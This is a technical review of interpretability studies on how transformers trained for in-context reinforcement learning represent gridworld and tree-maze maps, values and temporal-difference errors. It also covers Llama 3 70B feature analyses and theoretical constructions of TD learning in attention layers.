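Fang and Rajan found that the alignment increased as the context got longer, which they call in-context structure learning. They measured the alignment in each layer and in contexts with and without a reward. They plot the scores but don't give numbers in the text, so the upward trend is easier to rely on than the size of the effect.

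The bias in the measure probably can't explain this trend. The baseline is the score of a network that represents all squares as equally different, and it should stay the same as the context grows because the number of squares and the number of dimensions don't change. It could still shift if the activations spread over more or fewer of the 512 dimensions with longer context.

The similar appearance of neighbouring squares can't fully explain it either. Copying the 10 numbers into the residual stream would give some alignment with the grid, but the numbers don't change as the agent explores. The network might still use experience mainly to sharpen the existing similarity. Fang and Rajan tested environments without spatially correlated vectors, but these were mostly tree mazes, so it is less clear how well the gridworld network would form a map if neighbouring squares looked nothing alike.

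The contexts without reward help to rule out the possibility that the network encodes only each square's distance from the goal or the best action there. Such an encoding would also align partly with the grid, because neighbouring squares usually have similar distances and often the same best action. But until a reward appears in the context, the network has no information about which squares are close to the goal in this world.

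The training loss can explain why a network would learn about a gridworld before the reward appears in its context. In the top left corner of a grid, the best action is never up or left, wherever the goal is. A network that can recognise a corner before finding the reward will therefore make better predictions on short contexts. Once the reward appears, the network also needs to represent how the query square relates to the goal.

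### The same place in worlds that look different

A network could map every world perfectly and still encode each one differently. In the three-square corridor, it might put the squares at −1, 0 and 1 along one direction in the first world and along a perpendicular direction in the second. Kernel alignment would be 1 in both, because CKA ignores rotations. But the left-hand square would have a different vector in each world, so a later layer couldn't use the same weights to recognise "the left-hand end" in both.

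Fang and Rajan therefore used correlations to compare the representations of corresponding squares across environments directly. They could do this because the same network processes both worlds, so each axis of its representations means the same thing in both. The network came to represent a given square similarly in different gridworlds, even though the square looked different in each. They call this cross-context alignment. In tree mazes, the effect was weaker and the representations distinguished positions more coarsely. The paper again reports the correlations only in plots.

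The network could align gridworlds by using their edges. If the context contains four successful steps to the right in a row, the first square must be in the leftmost column and the last in the rightmost. Other moves then determine the columns of the squares they connect, and vertical moves determine the rows, so each new observation can be assigned a position. Fang and Rajan's correlations don't show whether the network does this, but it would explain why the alignment appears only after enough experience has accumulated.

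The goals may also confound this comparison. The test gridworlds use only two goal squares, so many pairs of worlds have their goal in the same place. If the network encodes distance to the goal, a given square will have the same value in both worlds of such a pair, whatever it looks like. Comparing only worlds with different goals, or only contexts without reward, would distinguish a code for position from a code for distance to the goal.

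Fang and Rajan also compare the network's representations to computations associated with the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which support memory and navigation in mammals. They suggest that their findings may be relevant to how animals learn quickly in new places, but this is a hypothesis, since the experiments are on transformers.

### Drawing a map or filling one in

All the gridworlds have the same layout, which limits what the alignment can show about how the network forms an accurate map of an unfamiliar grid. The network might work out from the recorded steps which squares are connected. Or it might have stored the 5×5 layout in its weights during training and use the context only to find out which appearance belongs to which place. Fang and Rajan's measurements would look much the same in both cases.

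The second possibility is still an achievement, because the network has to place up to 25 unfamiliar vectors correctly, but it would be less general than "structure learning" suggests. It also fits the strong alignment across gridworlds particularly well, because they would all share one stored map.

A grid with an extra wall could distinguish the two:

```
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . # . .
. . # . .
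. . # . .
```

Here # is a square the agent can't enter. To get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, the agent has to go up to the second row, cross over and come back down. If the context shows the agent walking around the wall, a network that works out connections should represent the squares on either side of the wall as further apart than in an open grid. A network that fills in a stored map would still represent them as close together, and might output a move into the wall. The maze transformers studied by Spies and colleagues had to use the connections in each new maze, although each token always stood for the same square.

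Fang and Rajan trained and selected a separate network for the tree mazes. If it used strategies similar to those of the gridworld network, that would suggest this kind of training tends to produce them. It would not show that either network's map would work for the other family of environments, or that one network could learn a map format that works for both. To test that, researchers would have to train one network on both families, fit a probe for position or distance in one family, and apply it to the other.

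There is also little evidence on how the results vary between networks trained in the same way. An appendix repeats the kernel alignment analysis with additional "seeds", but these are new environments given to the selected network, not networks trained from new random initialisations. The repetitions show that the result isn't peculiar to one world, but they wouldn't reveal whether only the best of the trained networks had formed a map. Fang and Rajan could check this with the networks they already trained, and also test whether those with better maps collected more reward.

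The evidence is therefore strongest for one of the four earlier senses of "general", which is working in new environments within one family. Even these environments have the same layout with a different appearance.

### A map is not yet an explanation of behaviour

Kernel alignment and correlations, like probes, can't show that the network uses its map to choose a move. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Park and colleagues (2025), who showed that a language model's representations suddenly reorganise as the context grows, with Lepori and colleagues (2026), who argued that the model may not be able to use the new representations in its later predictions. If that can happen in a language model, a rising alignment score may not explain a gridworld transformer's success.

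Even a map that the network uses may leave much of its behaviour unexplained. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Interventions showed that it contains a faithful street map and navigates with it, although its routes had suggested that the map was incoherent. The model stores its representations of intersections in superposition, and its routes can be wrong even when the map is right. Fang and Rajan's transformer, by contrast, performs very well, but the role of its map is still unknown. They conclude from further experiments that it chooses actions using intermediate results stored in its context, and not by either of the standard methods of reinforcement learning.

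## Whether that transformer plans a route or computes values

For each query square, Fang and Rajan's transformer has to turn what it has stored about the world into a single move. The two standard ways to do this in reinforcement learning are to learn how valuable each square is or to work out a route. Fang and Rajan looked for traces of both, but whether they have ruled both out depends partly on what counts as planning.

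### The traces each method should leave

In value learning, the agent keeps an estimate for each square of how much reward it can expect from there, and moves to the neighbour with the highest estimate. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and every step on the way multiplies that by a factor γ, a square d steps from the goal has the value

V = γ^d

With γ = 0.9, a square next to the goal is worth 0.9 and a square two steps away is worth 0.81. Q-learning, for example, learns such values through repeated corrections. Researchers call it model-free because it doesn't store which squares connect. If the transformer worked this way, a probe should be able to read the query square's value from the transformer's activations wherever the transformer moves sensibly.

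Route planning is model-based because it uses a model of where each move leads. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes one form, decision-time planning, as unrolling the model forward from the current state to output a single action for that state. The agent plans again at the next state.

Suppose the context contains the steps A→B, B→C and C→G, where G is the goal, and the query is A. A transformer that plans at decision time has to connect these steps while it processes the query. Its activations at the query token should then contain information about B and C, and its choice should depend on the step B→C, unless the context contains another route to G.

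### Value in the gridworld

Fang and Rajan could decode value from the network's activations in the gridworld, but decoding worked better when they defined value by the straight-line distance to the goal than by the number of steps the agent has to take. This makes the result weaker evidence for value learning.

Two squares are enough to show the difference:

```
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . Y . .
. . . . .
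G . . Z .
```

The agent can't move diagonally, so it needs four steps to get from Y to G and three to get from Z to G. In a straight line, though, Y is slightly closer. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Square | Steps to G | Straight-line distance | Value by steps | Value by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 4 | 2.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Z | 3 | 3.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An agent that learned values from its moves would rank Z above Y, because each correction passes value back by one step. Only a system that represents the grid as a flat surface would rank them the other way.

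The two are easy to confuse when using a probe. If the goal is in a corner of a 5×5 grid, the two distances have a correlation of about 0.97 across the 25 squares. A probe could therefore predict step-based value quite well from a network that stored only the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and never computed a value. So comparing the two definitions is more informative than the success of either probe.

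The comparison doesn't rule out an unusual kind of value, one based on straight-line distance to the goal. On an open grid, an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the shortest straight-line distance to the goal also takes a shortest route, so a network could use such a value to choose its moves. The result is therefore evidence against values learned step by step from experience, but not against every number that increases as the agent gets closer to the goal.

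### Value in the tree mazes

Tree mazes make it harder to confuse value with straight-line distance, because the agent can be close to the reward in a drawing of the maze and still have to go back to the root and down another branch to reach it.

The mazes have 127 states, the size of a tree with seven levels in which every corridor forks in two. Fang and Rajan could decode value in these mazes only within two to three steps of the reward. If the reward is at the end of a corridor on the lowest level, just four states are within two steps of it and six are within three, counting the reward's own state.

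The root is one of the places where the agent must choose between left and right, and it is six steps from such a reward. A value signal that fades after three steps can't explain the choice there, and it can't make an agent in a distant corridor turn back.

A failed probe is only weak evidence that a value is absent, especially here, because values get closer together as the distance grows. With γ = 0.9, the values at two and three steps differ by 0.08, but those at nine and ten steps differ by only 0.04. A probe might miss such small differences even if the network contained them. But the network would also have to use them to act, and a signal too faint for a probe seems unlikely to support near-perfect behaviour.

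### Which recorded steps affect the choice

To test for route planning, Fang and Rajan used a method called integrated gradients to measure how much each recorded step contributes to the action. A plain gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, so it can mislead when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function that rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

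Integrated gradients, which they introduced in the same paper, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way. The attribution to input i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is an output of the network and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

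Fang and Rajan's network gave little weight to the steps midway along the route from the query to the reward. This is evidence against route planning at decision time, because a network that joined the route's steps at the query should depend on all of them.

The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. Fang and Rajan's baseline removed only the actions from the recorded steps, leaving the states unchanged. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an input equal to its baseline always gets zero attribution, because the attribution is multiplied by the difference between them, (x_i − x′_i). The analysis therefore measures the effect of the recorded actions but gives the recorded states zero attribution, whatever their effect.

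A planner may not need most of those actions. In the example above, it could find the chain from A to G by matching states, since one step ends in B and another begins there. It would then need only the action that led from A to B. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed worked from links with no actions. A planner that matched states in this way would give little weight to the actions midway along the route, even though it used the steps they belong to.

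Low attribution also doesn't always mean that an input is unnecessary. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 3) as the input. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input. Yet setting x₂ to zero would also make the output zero. A route is similar to a minimum in that one broken link makes it useless.

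### Hiding the middle of the route

Fang and Rajan therefore also needed an intervention. They used attention ablation, which sets chosen attention weights to zero so that one token can't attend to certain others. When they blocked the query token's attention to the steps midway along the route, the network's choice didn't change.

This avoids both problems with the attributions, because hiding a step from the query hides its states and reward as well as its action, and hiding a step that the choice needs would change the choice. It is the best evidence that the query token does not put the route together from its parts.

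The ablation evidence is more convincing for tree mazes than for gridworlds. A tree has only one direct path between two states, so a planner that is missing a link in that path has no alternative. On an open grid, there are six shortest routes from Y to G alone, and a planner that lost the steps of one route might use another. Even in a tree, most queries are easy, as shown below, so the ablation is most informative at the few states where the agent has to choose a branch.

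A more basic limit of the ablation is that it only stops the query from reading the steps. The stored steps can read one another in earlier layers, so information about the middle of the route may already have reached tokens that the query can still read. If A→B already contains the relevant information from B→C, the query doesn't need to read B→C. Fang and Rajan's own explanation relies on this kind of transfer.

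### The gridworld account

Fang and Rajan propose that the gridworld network works in three stages:

1. The network stitches neighbouring steps together into a flat map. If one stored step goes right from A to B and another goes up from B to C, for example, C must be one square to the right of A and one square above it.
2. In layer 2 of its three layers, the network computes the angle from the query square to the goal.
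3. The network converts the angle into an action.

Suppose the goal is three columns to the right and one row up. Its direction is about 18° above horizontal, so the closest move is "right". After that move, the goal is two columns to the right and one row up, at an angle of about 27°, and "right" is still the best choice. The agent can follow this rule all the way to the goal, and the network never has to represent the squares in between.

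This account can also explain why straight-line value was easier to decode. The line from the query square to the goal has a direction and a length. If the network represents both, the action would depend on the direction, and value would be an incidental feature that a probe can decode from the length.

The evidence for the first two stages comes mainly from reading activations. Kernel alignment and correlations suggest a map, and decoding suggests an angle. The claim that the query doesn't need the steps midway along the route is based on ablation. The ablation result is consistent with the other evidence, but it doesn't show that the network uses the angle. Many other methods would also work without those steps, including comparing the coordinates of the query and the goal without computing an angle.

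The angle is also closely tied to the best action. If the best action is "right", the goal must lie to the right, so a probe could predict the angle fairly well from the upcoming action alone. One check is to test whether the probe can still tell a goal at 5° from one at 35° among queries with the same best action. A more direct test would be to copy the layer 2 representation of the angle from one query into another and see whether the agent sets off in the new direction.

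Moving by angle should fail in the walled grid described earlier, because the direction from one bottom corner to the other leads straight into the wall. A route planner might succeed if its map included the wall.

### The tree-maze account

The angle would be no use in a tree maze, and Fang and Rajan propose a different method there. A small tree with the reward at state 6 shows how it works:

```
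          1
        /   \
      2       3
     / \     / \
    4   5   6   7
            G
```

The path from the root (state 1) to the reward (state 6) passes through state 3. The agent needs to choose a branch only at states 1 and 3, where it should go right and left respectively. From states 2, 4, 5 and 7, it should go back towards the root.

The same is true of the full maze. Of its 127 states, only 6 require a left or right choice, 120 require going back, and one is the reward. A network that always went back would therefore be right in about 95% of the states without any information about the reward's location, but it would end up at the root and never reach the reward.

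According to Fang and Rajan, the network exploits this:

1. In the stored steps, the network tags those that lie on the path from the root to the reward.
2. When the query arrives, the network looks up whether the query state has a tag.
3. If it has none, the agent goes back. If it has one, the agent turns left or right to follow the path.

Suppose the query is state 5 in the small tree. It has no tag, so the agent goes back to 2 and then to 1. State 1 has a tag, and the stored step from 1 to 3 contains the action "right". The agent takes that action and reaches 3, where another lookup gives "left", which leads to 6. Each move takes one lookup, and the model never has to assemble the whole route 5, 2, 1, 3, 6 at the query token.

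As in the gridworld, decoding supports the claim about what the network stores (here, the tags), and ablation supports the claim about which stored steps the query has to read. Removing the tag at a single fork, while leaving the rest of the stored step unchanged, would test the link between the two. If the account is right, the agent should turn back at that fork, because the network would treat it like any other state off the path. Adding a false tag to the step from 1 to 2 should also draw the agent towards the wrong branch, or at least make its choice at the root less certain.

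The two methods have little in common apart from storing partial results in the context. The gridworld method uses a direction on a flat surface, while the tree-maze method uses membership of a path. If both accounts are right, looking for the gridworld's angle in a tree maze would turn up nothing useful.

### Planning before the question arrives

Fang and Rajan describe the network's strategies as "not interpretable as standard model-free or model-based planning". They attribute its learning to "caching intermediate computations within the model's memory tokens" (the tokens for the stored steps) and accessing them at decision time.

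They define decision time by location, as the computation in the stream of activations at the query token. Anything the network computes at the stored steps comes before decision time, because those tokens precede the query and can't depend on it. By this definition, the tree-maze network looks up a route at decision time instead of planning one.

But the network still has to determine which steps to tag. If it starts at the reward and tags outwards until it reaches the root, it has searched the maze for a path. Searching before it receives the query doesn't obviously make this any less of a plan. A person who marks the way to the exit on a map, and later only checks whether they are standing on the line, planned the route when they marked it.

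In what Alver and Precup call background planning, a reinforcement learning agent plans ahead of time by simulating experience with its model and continually improving its value estimates for states in general. When it has to act, it only looks up the estimates for its current state. The network likewise computes its tags ahead of time, and they help with any query. But a tag is not a value estimate, and nobody has shown that the network simulates experience to produce it.

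Many researchers define planning more broadly, as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. Computing the tags would probably count, because the network derives them from recorded connections and, together with the rule "go back if there is no tag", they specify the right action at all 126 states other than the reward.

Applying the earlier definition of a plan leads to a similar answer. The tags represent states several steps ahead, and the network forms them before it acts. The proposed edits would test whether its behaviour depends on them. The gridworld angle fits this definition much less well. Like the stored goal side in the T-shaped corridor, it represents where the goal is but not how to get there.

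Fang and Rajan's negative result mostly concerns when the network works out the route. It is good evidence against a search that begins when the query arrives, but not against one that finished beforehand. Their account of the tree mazes may even describe such an earlier search.

Three layers are too few for the network to tag outwards one link at a time, because the path has six links and the query needs a layer to look up the result. The network would have to cover several links per layer, as the path-finding transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did by merging sets of reachable nodes.

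The transformer might also tag the path without searching for it. Suppose it has already given every state an address made of the turns that lead there from the root. If the reward's address is left-right-left-left-right-left, the state left-right-left must be on the path, because the reward's address begins with the same turns. The state left-left is off the path. One comparison per state would be enough to tag the whole path, without following the links between states. A probe could read the same tags from this network as from one that had searched for the path.

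A further ablation could help show whether the network passes tags along the path or compares addresses. Fang and Rajan hid the midway steps from the query. One could also hide these steps from the other stored steps once the addresses have formed. If the tags closer to the root then disappeared, the network must have been passing them along the path. If those tags survived, the network would more likely be comparing addresses.

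The agent's performance can't show whether it plans a route or computes values. Alver and Precup prove that, in their simplest forms, decision-time and background planning lead to equally good behaviour once both have an accurate enough model. An agent that searches at every step may then make the same moves as one that looks up results it computed earlier.

### What earlier studies inferred from behaviour

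Fang and Rajan contrast their conclusion with earlier studies that inferred model-based planning from the choices of trained agents. The best-known example is *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on many related tasks. It then tested the network on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-based from model-free control.

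The version in that study has a starting state and two second-stage states, S₂ and S₃. Action 1 leads to S₂ 75% of the time and to S₃ 25% of the time, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. One second-stage state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The state with the higher reward probability changes from episode to episode, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

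Trials with a rare outcome are the informative ones. Suppose the agent takes action 1, reaches S₃, which that action rarely leads to, and gets a reward. A simple model-free agent repeats action 1 because a reward followed it. An agent that uses the transition odds switches to action 2, the more reliable way to reach S₃. The trained network behaved like the second agent. By the usual standards in neuroscience, that implies model-based control, although *Learning to reinforcement learn* cautions that the same pattern has other interpretations.

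One such interpretation needs no look-ahead. Before the first reward, S₂ and S₃ are equally likely to be the good state, and after one reward in S₃, the probability that it is S₃ rises to 0.9. Because the transition odds are the same in every episode, the network could learn a fixed rule during training: take action 2 if S₃ is probably the good state, and action 1 otherwise. It would need to track only one probability, and it would switch actions after a rare reward exactly as a planner would.

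*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports this kind of explanation. It argues that the activations of recurrent meta-reinforcement-learning agents work as belief states, which summarise what past experience implies about the current task, and suggests that this helps explain the agents' apparently model-based behaviour.

*Been There, Done That* (2018) made the behavioural test more demanding by giving an agent with a memory for past episodes a version of the two-step task in which a cue refers back to an earlier episode. The agent can then use four strategies: model-free or model-based learning from recent trials, and model-free or model-based use of the remembered episode. The test can separate strategies only when they lead to different choices, so it can't distinguish an agent that looks ahead when the cue appears from one that retrieves a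 conclusion it stored with the memory if both make the same choice.

Fang and Rajan's shortcut test has the same limitation. On an open grid, knowing the angle to the goal would be enough for an agent to take the shortcuts, though many researchers would see them as a sign of model-based planning.

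## Prediction-error signals in a language model playing a gridworld

Fang and Rajan's transformer showed little sign of learning values step by step, but a study of the much larger language model Llama 3 70B found evidence of such learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the model written records of gridworld episodes and found features in its activations that rise and fall with the error signal that drives Q-learning.

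### The temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the part in brackets in the Q-learning update described earlier:

δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The prediction error is the reward plus the discounted value of the state the agent reached, minus the value the agent had expected. A positive error means the move turned out better than expected.

In Demircan and colleagues' grid, moving into the goal earns +1, every other move earns −1, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the agent's estimate for moving right from square A is −2. The move leads to square B, where the best action has an estimate of −0.5. The error is

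δ = −1 + 0.99 × (−0.5) − (−2) = 0.505

With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for moving right from A rises from −2 to about −1.95. The error is positive even though the reward was negative, because B was better than the old estimate implied.

### Predicting another agent's moves

Llama's task was to predict each next move made by Q-learning agents, not to choose the moves itself. Fifty agents each learned to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5×5 grid, and Llama read their episodes as text, with the coordinates, move and points for every step. The agents explored less and less over the first 15 episodes, and after that always took the move with the highest estimated value.

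Demircan and colleagues analysed the first 320 observations of each record. They took Llama's activations at the word "go", just before the move. By that point the text already included the reward from the previous move and the square that move led to, so Llama had the information to compute that move's error.

Llama's predictions improved as the record got longer, and they were worse when random rewards of +1 and −1 replaced the real ones. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were exploring. Later in the record, removing them lowered the probability Llama gave to the correct move, but by well under ten percentage points. Llama could therefore do much of this task without using reward. Once an agent stops exploring, it takes much the same route every time, so a model can predict its moves well by copying that route.

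### Matching features to values and errors

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. They correlated each autoencoder's features with the Q-values and TD errors of the agent that had produced the record, and reported the best match in each layer.

Picking the best of many features inflates the correlation, but the researchers ran the same search on two comparison signals, one from a "myopic" learner with γ = 0, which learns only the immediate reward of each move, and one from a Q-learner trained on the random rewards. The real agent's values had the highest correlations throughout the network, and its errors had the highest in most layers, though the myopic errors also correlated strongly. Demircan and colleagues mostly plot these results without numbers, but they report that four features from layer 40 onwards each had a correlation of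 at least 0.75 with the TD error.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the TD error in this comparison is an average over all the steps so far. An average like this changes slowly, and two slowly changing quantities often correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

### Two tasks for comparison

In a second task, Llama made its own choices. It first went left or right to reach a state called "apple" or "orange", which gave no reward, and then went left or right again for a reward. It often learned the best route within 30 episodes, while the smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices somewhat better than the myopic learner did. The feature that best tracked the TD error was in layer 34 and had a correlation of 0.58 with it.

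This is a simplified version of the two-step task described earlier. A given choice always leads to the same state, so the task lacks the rare transitions that make the original test informative. An agent that remembered where each choice led and used that to plan could behave much like a Q-learner.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a graph of 15 nodes in three clusters. Each node has four neighbours, so nobody could predict the next word more than 25% of the time, and Llama managed 24.3%. TD learning applies here too, if the agent learns how often it will visit each node instead of how much reward it will get. These expected future visits, with later ones counting for less, are the successor representation M(s, s′). Its error is

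δ = 1_s + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where 1_s is a list with a 1 for the current node and 0 for the others. Llama's features matched the successor representation (up to 0.62) better than a simple table of transition probabilities (up to 0.49). The errors had correlations of up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a measure of how improbable each transition was.

### Suppressing the features

Demircan and colleagues then rebuilt the activations from the autoencoder's features with the error-like ones set to zero.

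| Task | Features set to zero | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | one, in layer 34 | lower rewards, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | four, in four different layers | worse predictions of the agents' moves |
| Graph | one, in layer 64 | accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the grid, the features in later layers also became less correlated with the Q-values and errors. As a control, the researchers suppressed the features in the same layers that had the lowest correlation with the TD error, and this had very little effect on Llama's predictions. But those features might hardly be active in this task, in which case suppressing them would do nothing. Features of similar strength that track something else, such as the agent's position, would be a better control.

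The suppression results show that the features matter for behaviour, but not that they carry a prediction error, because removing a feature that carried the reward or the agent's position could do similar damage. A more specific test would be to increase a feature's activation just after the agent moves right from A. If the feature works as an error signal in TD learning, Llama should give "right" a higher probability the next time the agent is at A, and its predictions for unrelated squares should stay the same. Demircan and colleagues don't report a test like this.

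### Reward, novelty or progress

The myopic learner and the random rewards were controls for the possibility that the features only track reward. The graph task has no rewards, which rules out this possibility for the feature suppressed there. But each task had its own autoencoders, and Demircan and colleagues don't show that the same feature tracks the error in all three, so we can't infer from the graph result what the grid features represent.

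Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation in the grid. TD errors shrink as an agent's estimates settle, but the squares become familiar over the same period, so a feature that measured novelty would shrink too. In the graph task, the low correlation with improbable transitions is evidence against a novelty signal, but the grid had no equivalent control. In a variant of the two-step task, the rewards or transitions changed halfway through, and the feature in layer 34 jumped when the TD error did, but a novelty signal would also have jumped.

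A feature could correlate with value just because it tracks progress through the episode. Along a shortest path in this grid, the correct Q-values are about −2.00 four steps from the goal, −1.01 at three steps, −0.01 at two and 1 at the last step. If the agent always takes the same route, the values rise by about one per step, and a feature that only counts steps will correlate with them almost perfectly.

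In the 2025 conference version, Demircan and colleagues added a 7×7 grid in which each episode starts from a random square, which weakens the link between value and the number of steps taken. Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves. A look-up rule that repeats the move made from the same square in the best episode so far had done about as well as Llama on the smaller grid, but fell to around chance on this one. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than they matched the look-up rule's values, and by a wider margin than before.

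Llama therefore isn't just repeating the best episode, but the larger grid doesn't rule out every simple method. The text gives the agent's coordinates, so Llama could compare them with where earlier episodes ended and predict a move in that direction. This method wouldn't need Q-values, although a feature for distance to the goal would still correlate with them.

The conference version also repeats most of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, with broadly similar results. Both models did worse than Llama on the two-step task, but their features correlated with the TD errors about as strongly. Features can apparently correlate strongly with TD errors even in a model that makes little use of the information.

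### Editing one fact at a time

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) suggests a better control, although it studies a different kind of agent. The researchers trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They describe it as a standard PPO agent with no memory mechanism and do not call it a transformer, so the study offers no direct evidence about transformers. PPO agents normally learn an explicit value estimate alongside their policy, and the researchers tested what this estimate depended on by changing only one part of an observation.

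One test swapped the inventories of an early and a late observation from the same episode. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs, both observations had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one. The agent gets most of its reward from first-time achievements, so a full inventory means less reward is left to earn. The inventory served partly as a measure of progress in the value estimate.

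The same method could distinguish between the explanations for Llama's features. One could take the record of the move from A and change only the square where the agent lands. If the best action there has an estimate of −0.5, the TD error is 0.505, as before. If it has an estimate of −3, the error is −1 − 2.97 + 2 = −1.97. Both versions have the same reward and number of steps. Novelty should also be about the same if the agent has visited both squares equally often and neither landing would be expected from the earlier record. Only a feature that responds to how good the new square is should change much.

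### How a transformer layer can carry out a TD update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early theoretical construction of a transformer that runs such a learning rule. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the construction in detail. The transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and each layer performs one TD update on the steps in the input. The approach extends earlier proofs that transformers can carry out gradient descent on examples in their input.

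Wang and colleagues' construction estimates the value of a fixed policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extended the idea to two methods that also improve the policy, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA is like Q-learning but uses the next action the agent actually took instead of the best one. Actor-critic uses the same kind of error to adjust a value estimate and a separate policy.

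Their SARSA construction needs only one layer with one attention head:

1. Each recorded step i becomes a column containing φ_i, γφ′_i and r_i. Here φ_i describes the state and action, φ′_i describes the next state and action, and r_i is the reward.
2. A final column contains the number 1 and the current weights w. The estimated value of a state and action is w·φ.
3. The attention score between step i and the final column is r_i + γw·φ′_i − w·φ_i, which is exactly the TD error δ_i.
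4. The head copies αφ_i from each step, multiplied by its score. Averaged over the n steps, this adds (α/n) Σ_i δ_i φ_i to w, which is the SARSA update.

If φ has a separate on-off entry for each state-action pair, w is a table of estimates. The attention score for the move from A to B would be 0.505, provided the agent's next action was the best one. With α = 0.1 and no other steps in the input, the layer would add 0.0505 to the entry for "right from A", as the ordinary update does.

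Standard attention weights can't represent prediction errors, because softmax makes the weights positive and an error can be negative. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by putting the error in the content that the heads copy and using the attention weights to select steps from similar states. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) constructs a two-layer network that approximates Q-learning.

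These constructions put the error in different places, which affects how to search for it in a trained network. Multiplying out the matrices in Wang and colleagues' version shows that the residual stream holds the error for each recorded step at that step's position. In Xie and colleagues' version, the residual stream holds the reward and both value estimates, and a linear probe could calculate the error from these. In Liang and Lai's version, the individual errors exist only as attention scores, so a search of the residual stream like the one in Llama could miss them.

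### From a possible algorithm to a trained network

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never reach them. Liang and Lai train their network to reproduce the SARSA update, so the algorithm is already in the training target. They prove that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them, some of the weights start at zero, and the training tasks are varied enough.

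Xie and colleagues prove that their weights are a global minimum of a training loss, but training may not reach it. Mo and colleagues calculate how long the last stage of training can take. Lowering their network's temperature τ brings it closer to true Q-learning, but in the worst case the number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving τ means 32 times as many steps.

Experiments are needed to show whether a particular network runs the algorithm. Liang and Lai's trained networks developed the predicted pattern of weights and performed well on new tasks. But those networks are small and were trained specifically to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas Llama learned to predict text. To show that Llama runs the algorithm, researchers would have to find the components that combine the reward with the two value estimates and then update the right estimate. Demircan and colleagues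 say that such a circuit-level account is still missing.

### Why Llama and the gridworld transformer might differ

Fang and Rajan's experiment differs from the one on Llama in several ways:

| | Fang and Rajan's network | Llama in the grid task |
|---|---|---|
| Training | best actions in many similar worlds | general text |
| Steps in the context | exploration | episodes of a Q-learning agent |
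| What it has to predict | the best action | that agent's next action |
| How squares appear | unfamiliar vectors | written coordinates |
| Layers | 3 | 80 |
| Test for value | decoding two definitions of value | correlation with a Q-learner's estimates |

The most important difference may be that the episodes came from a Q-learning agent. Such an agent chooses its moves from its Q-values, so tracking those values is a good way to predict its moves. Llama could be modelling the agent in the text without using TD learning to solve the grid itself. A simple test would be whether the error-like features still appear when Llama reads records from an agent that plans shortest routes. This explanation works less well for the two-step task, where Llama made most of the choices itself.

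The measurement methods could also explain some of the contrast. In Fang and Rajan's gridworld network, straight-line distance to the goal was a better match than Q-values, but Demircan and colleagues did not check whether this was also true of Llama's features. They also did not measure Llama's own expectations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) does this on reasoning problems by having the model finish its answer several times from each point and estimating the value from the results. Researchers could similarly have Llama finish the episode several times from each square of the grid, then compare its features with prediction errors calculated from its own results.

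The number of layers may also limit how far from the reward value can be decoded. In constructions that perform one TD update per layer, starting from estimates of zero, information about the reward moves back one step with each layer, so three layers could carry it only three steps. In the tree mazes, Fang and Rajan could decode value only within two to three steps of the reward, which roughly matches this limit. The match may be a coincidence, because values also become harder to distinguish farther from the reward. Training deeper networks on the same mazes would show whether the range grows with the number of layers.

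## Maps and plans inside a language model agent on text grids

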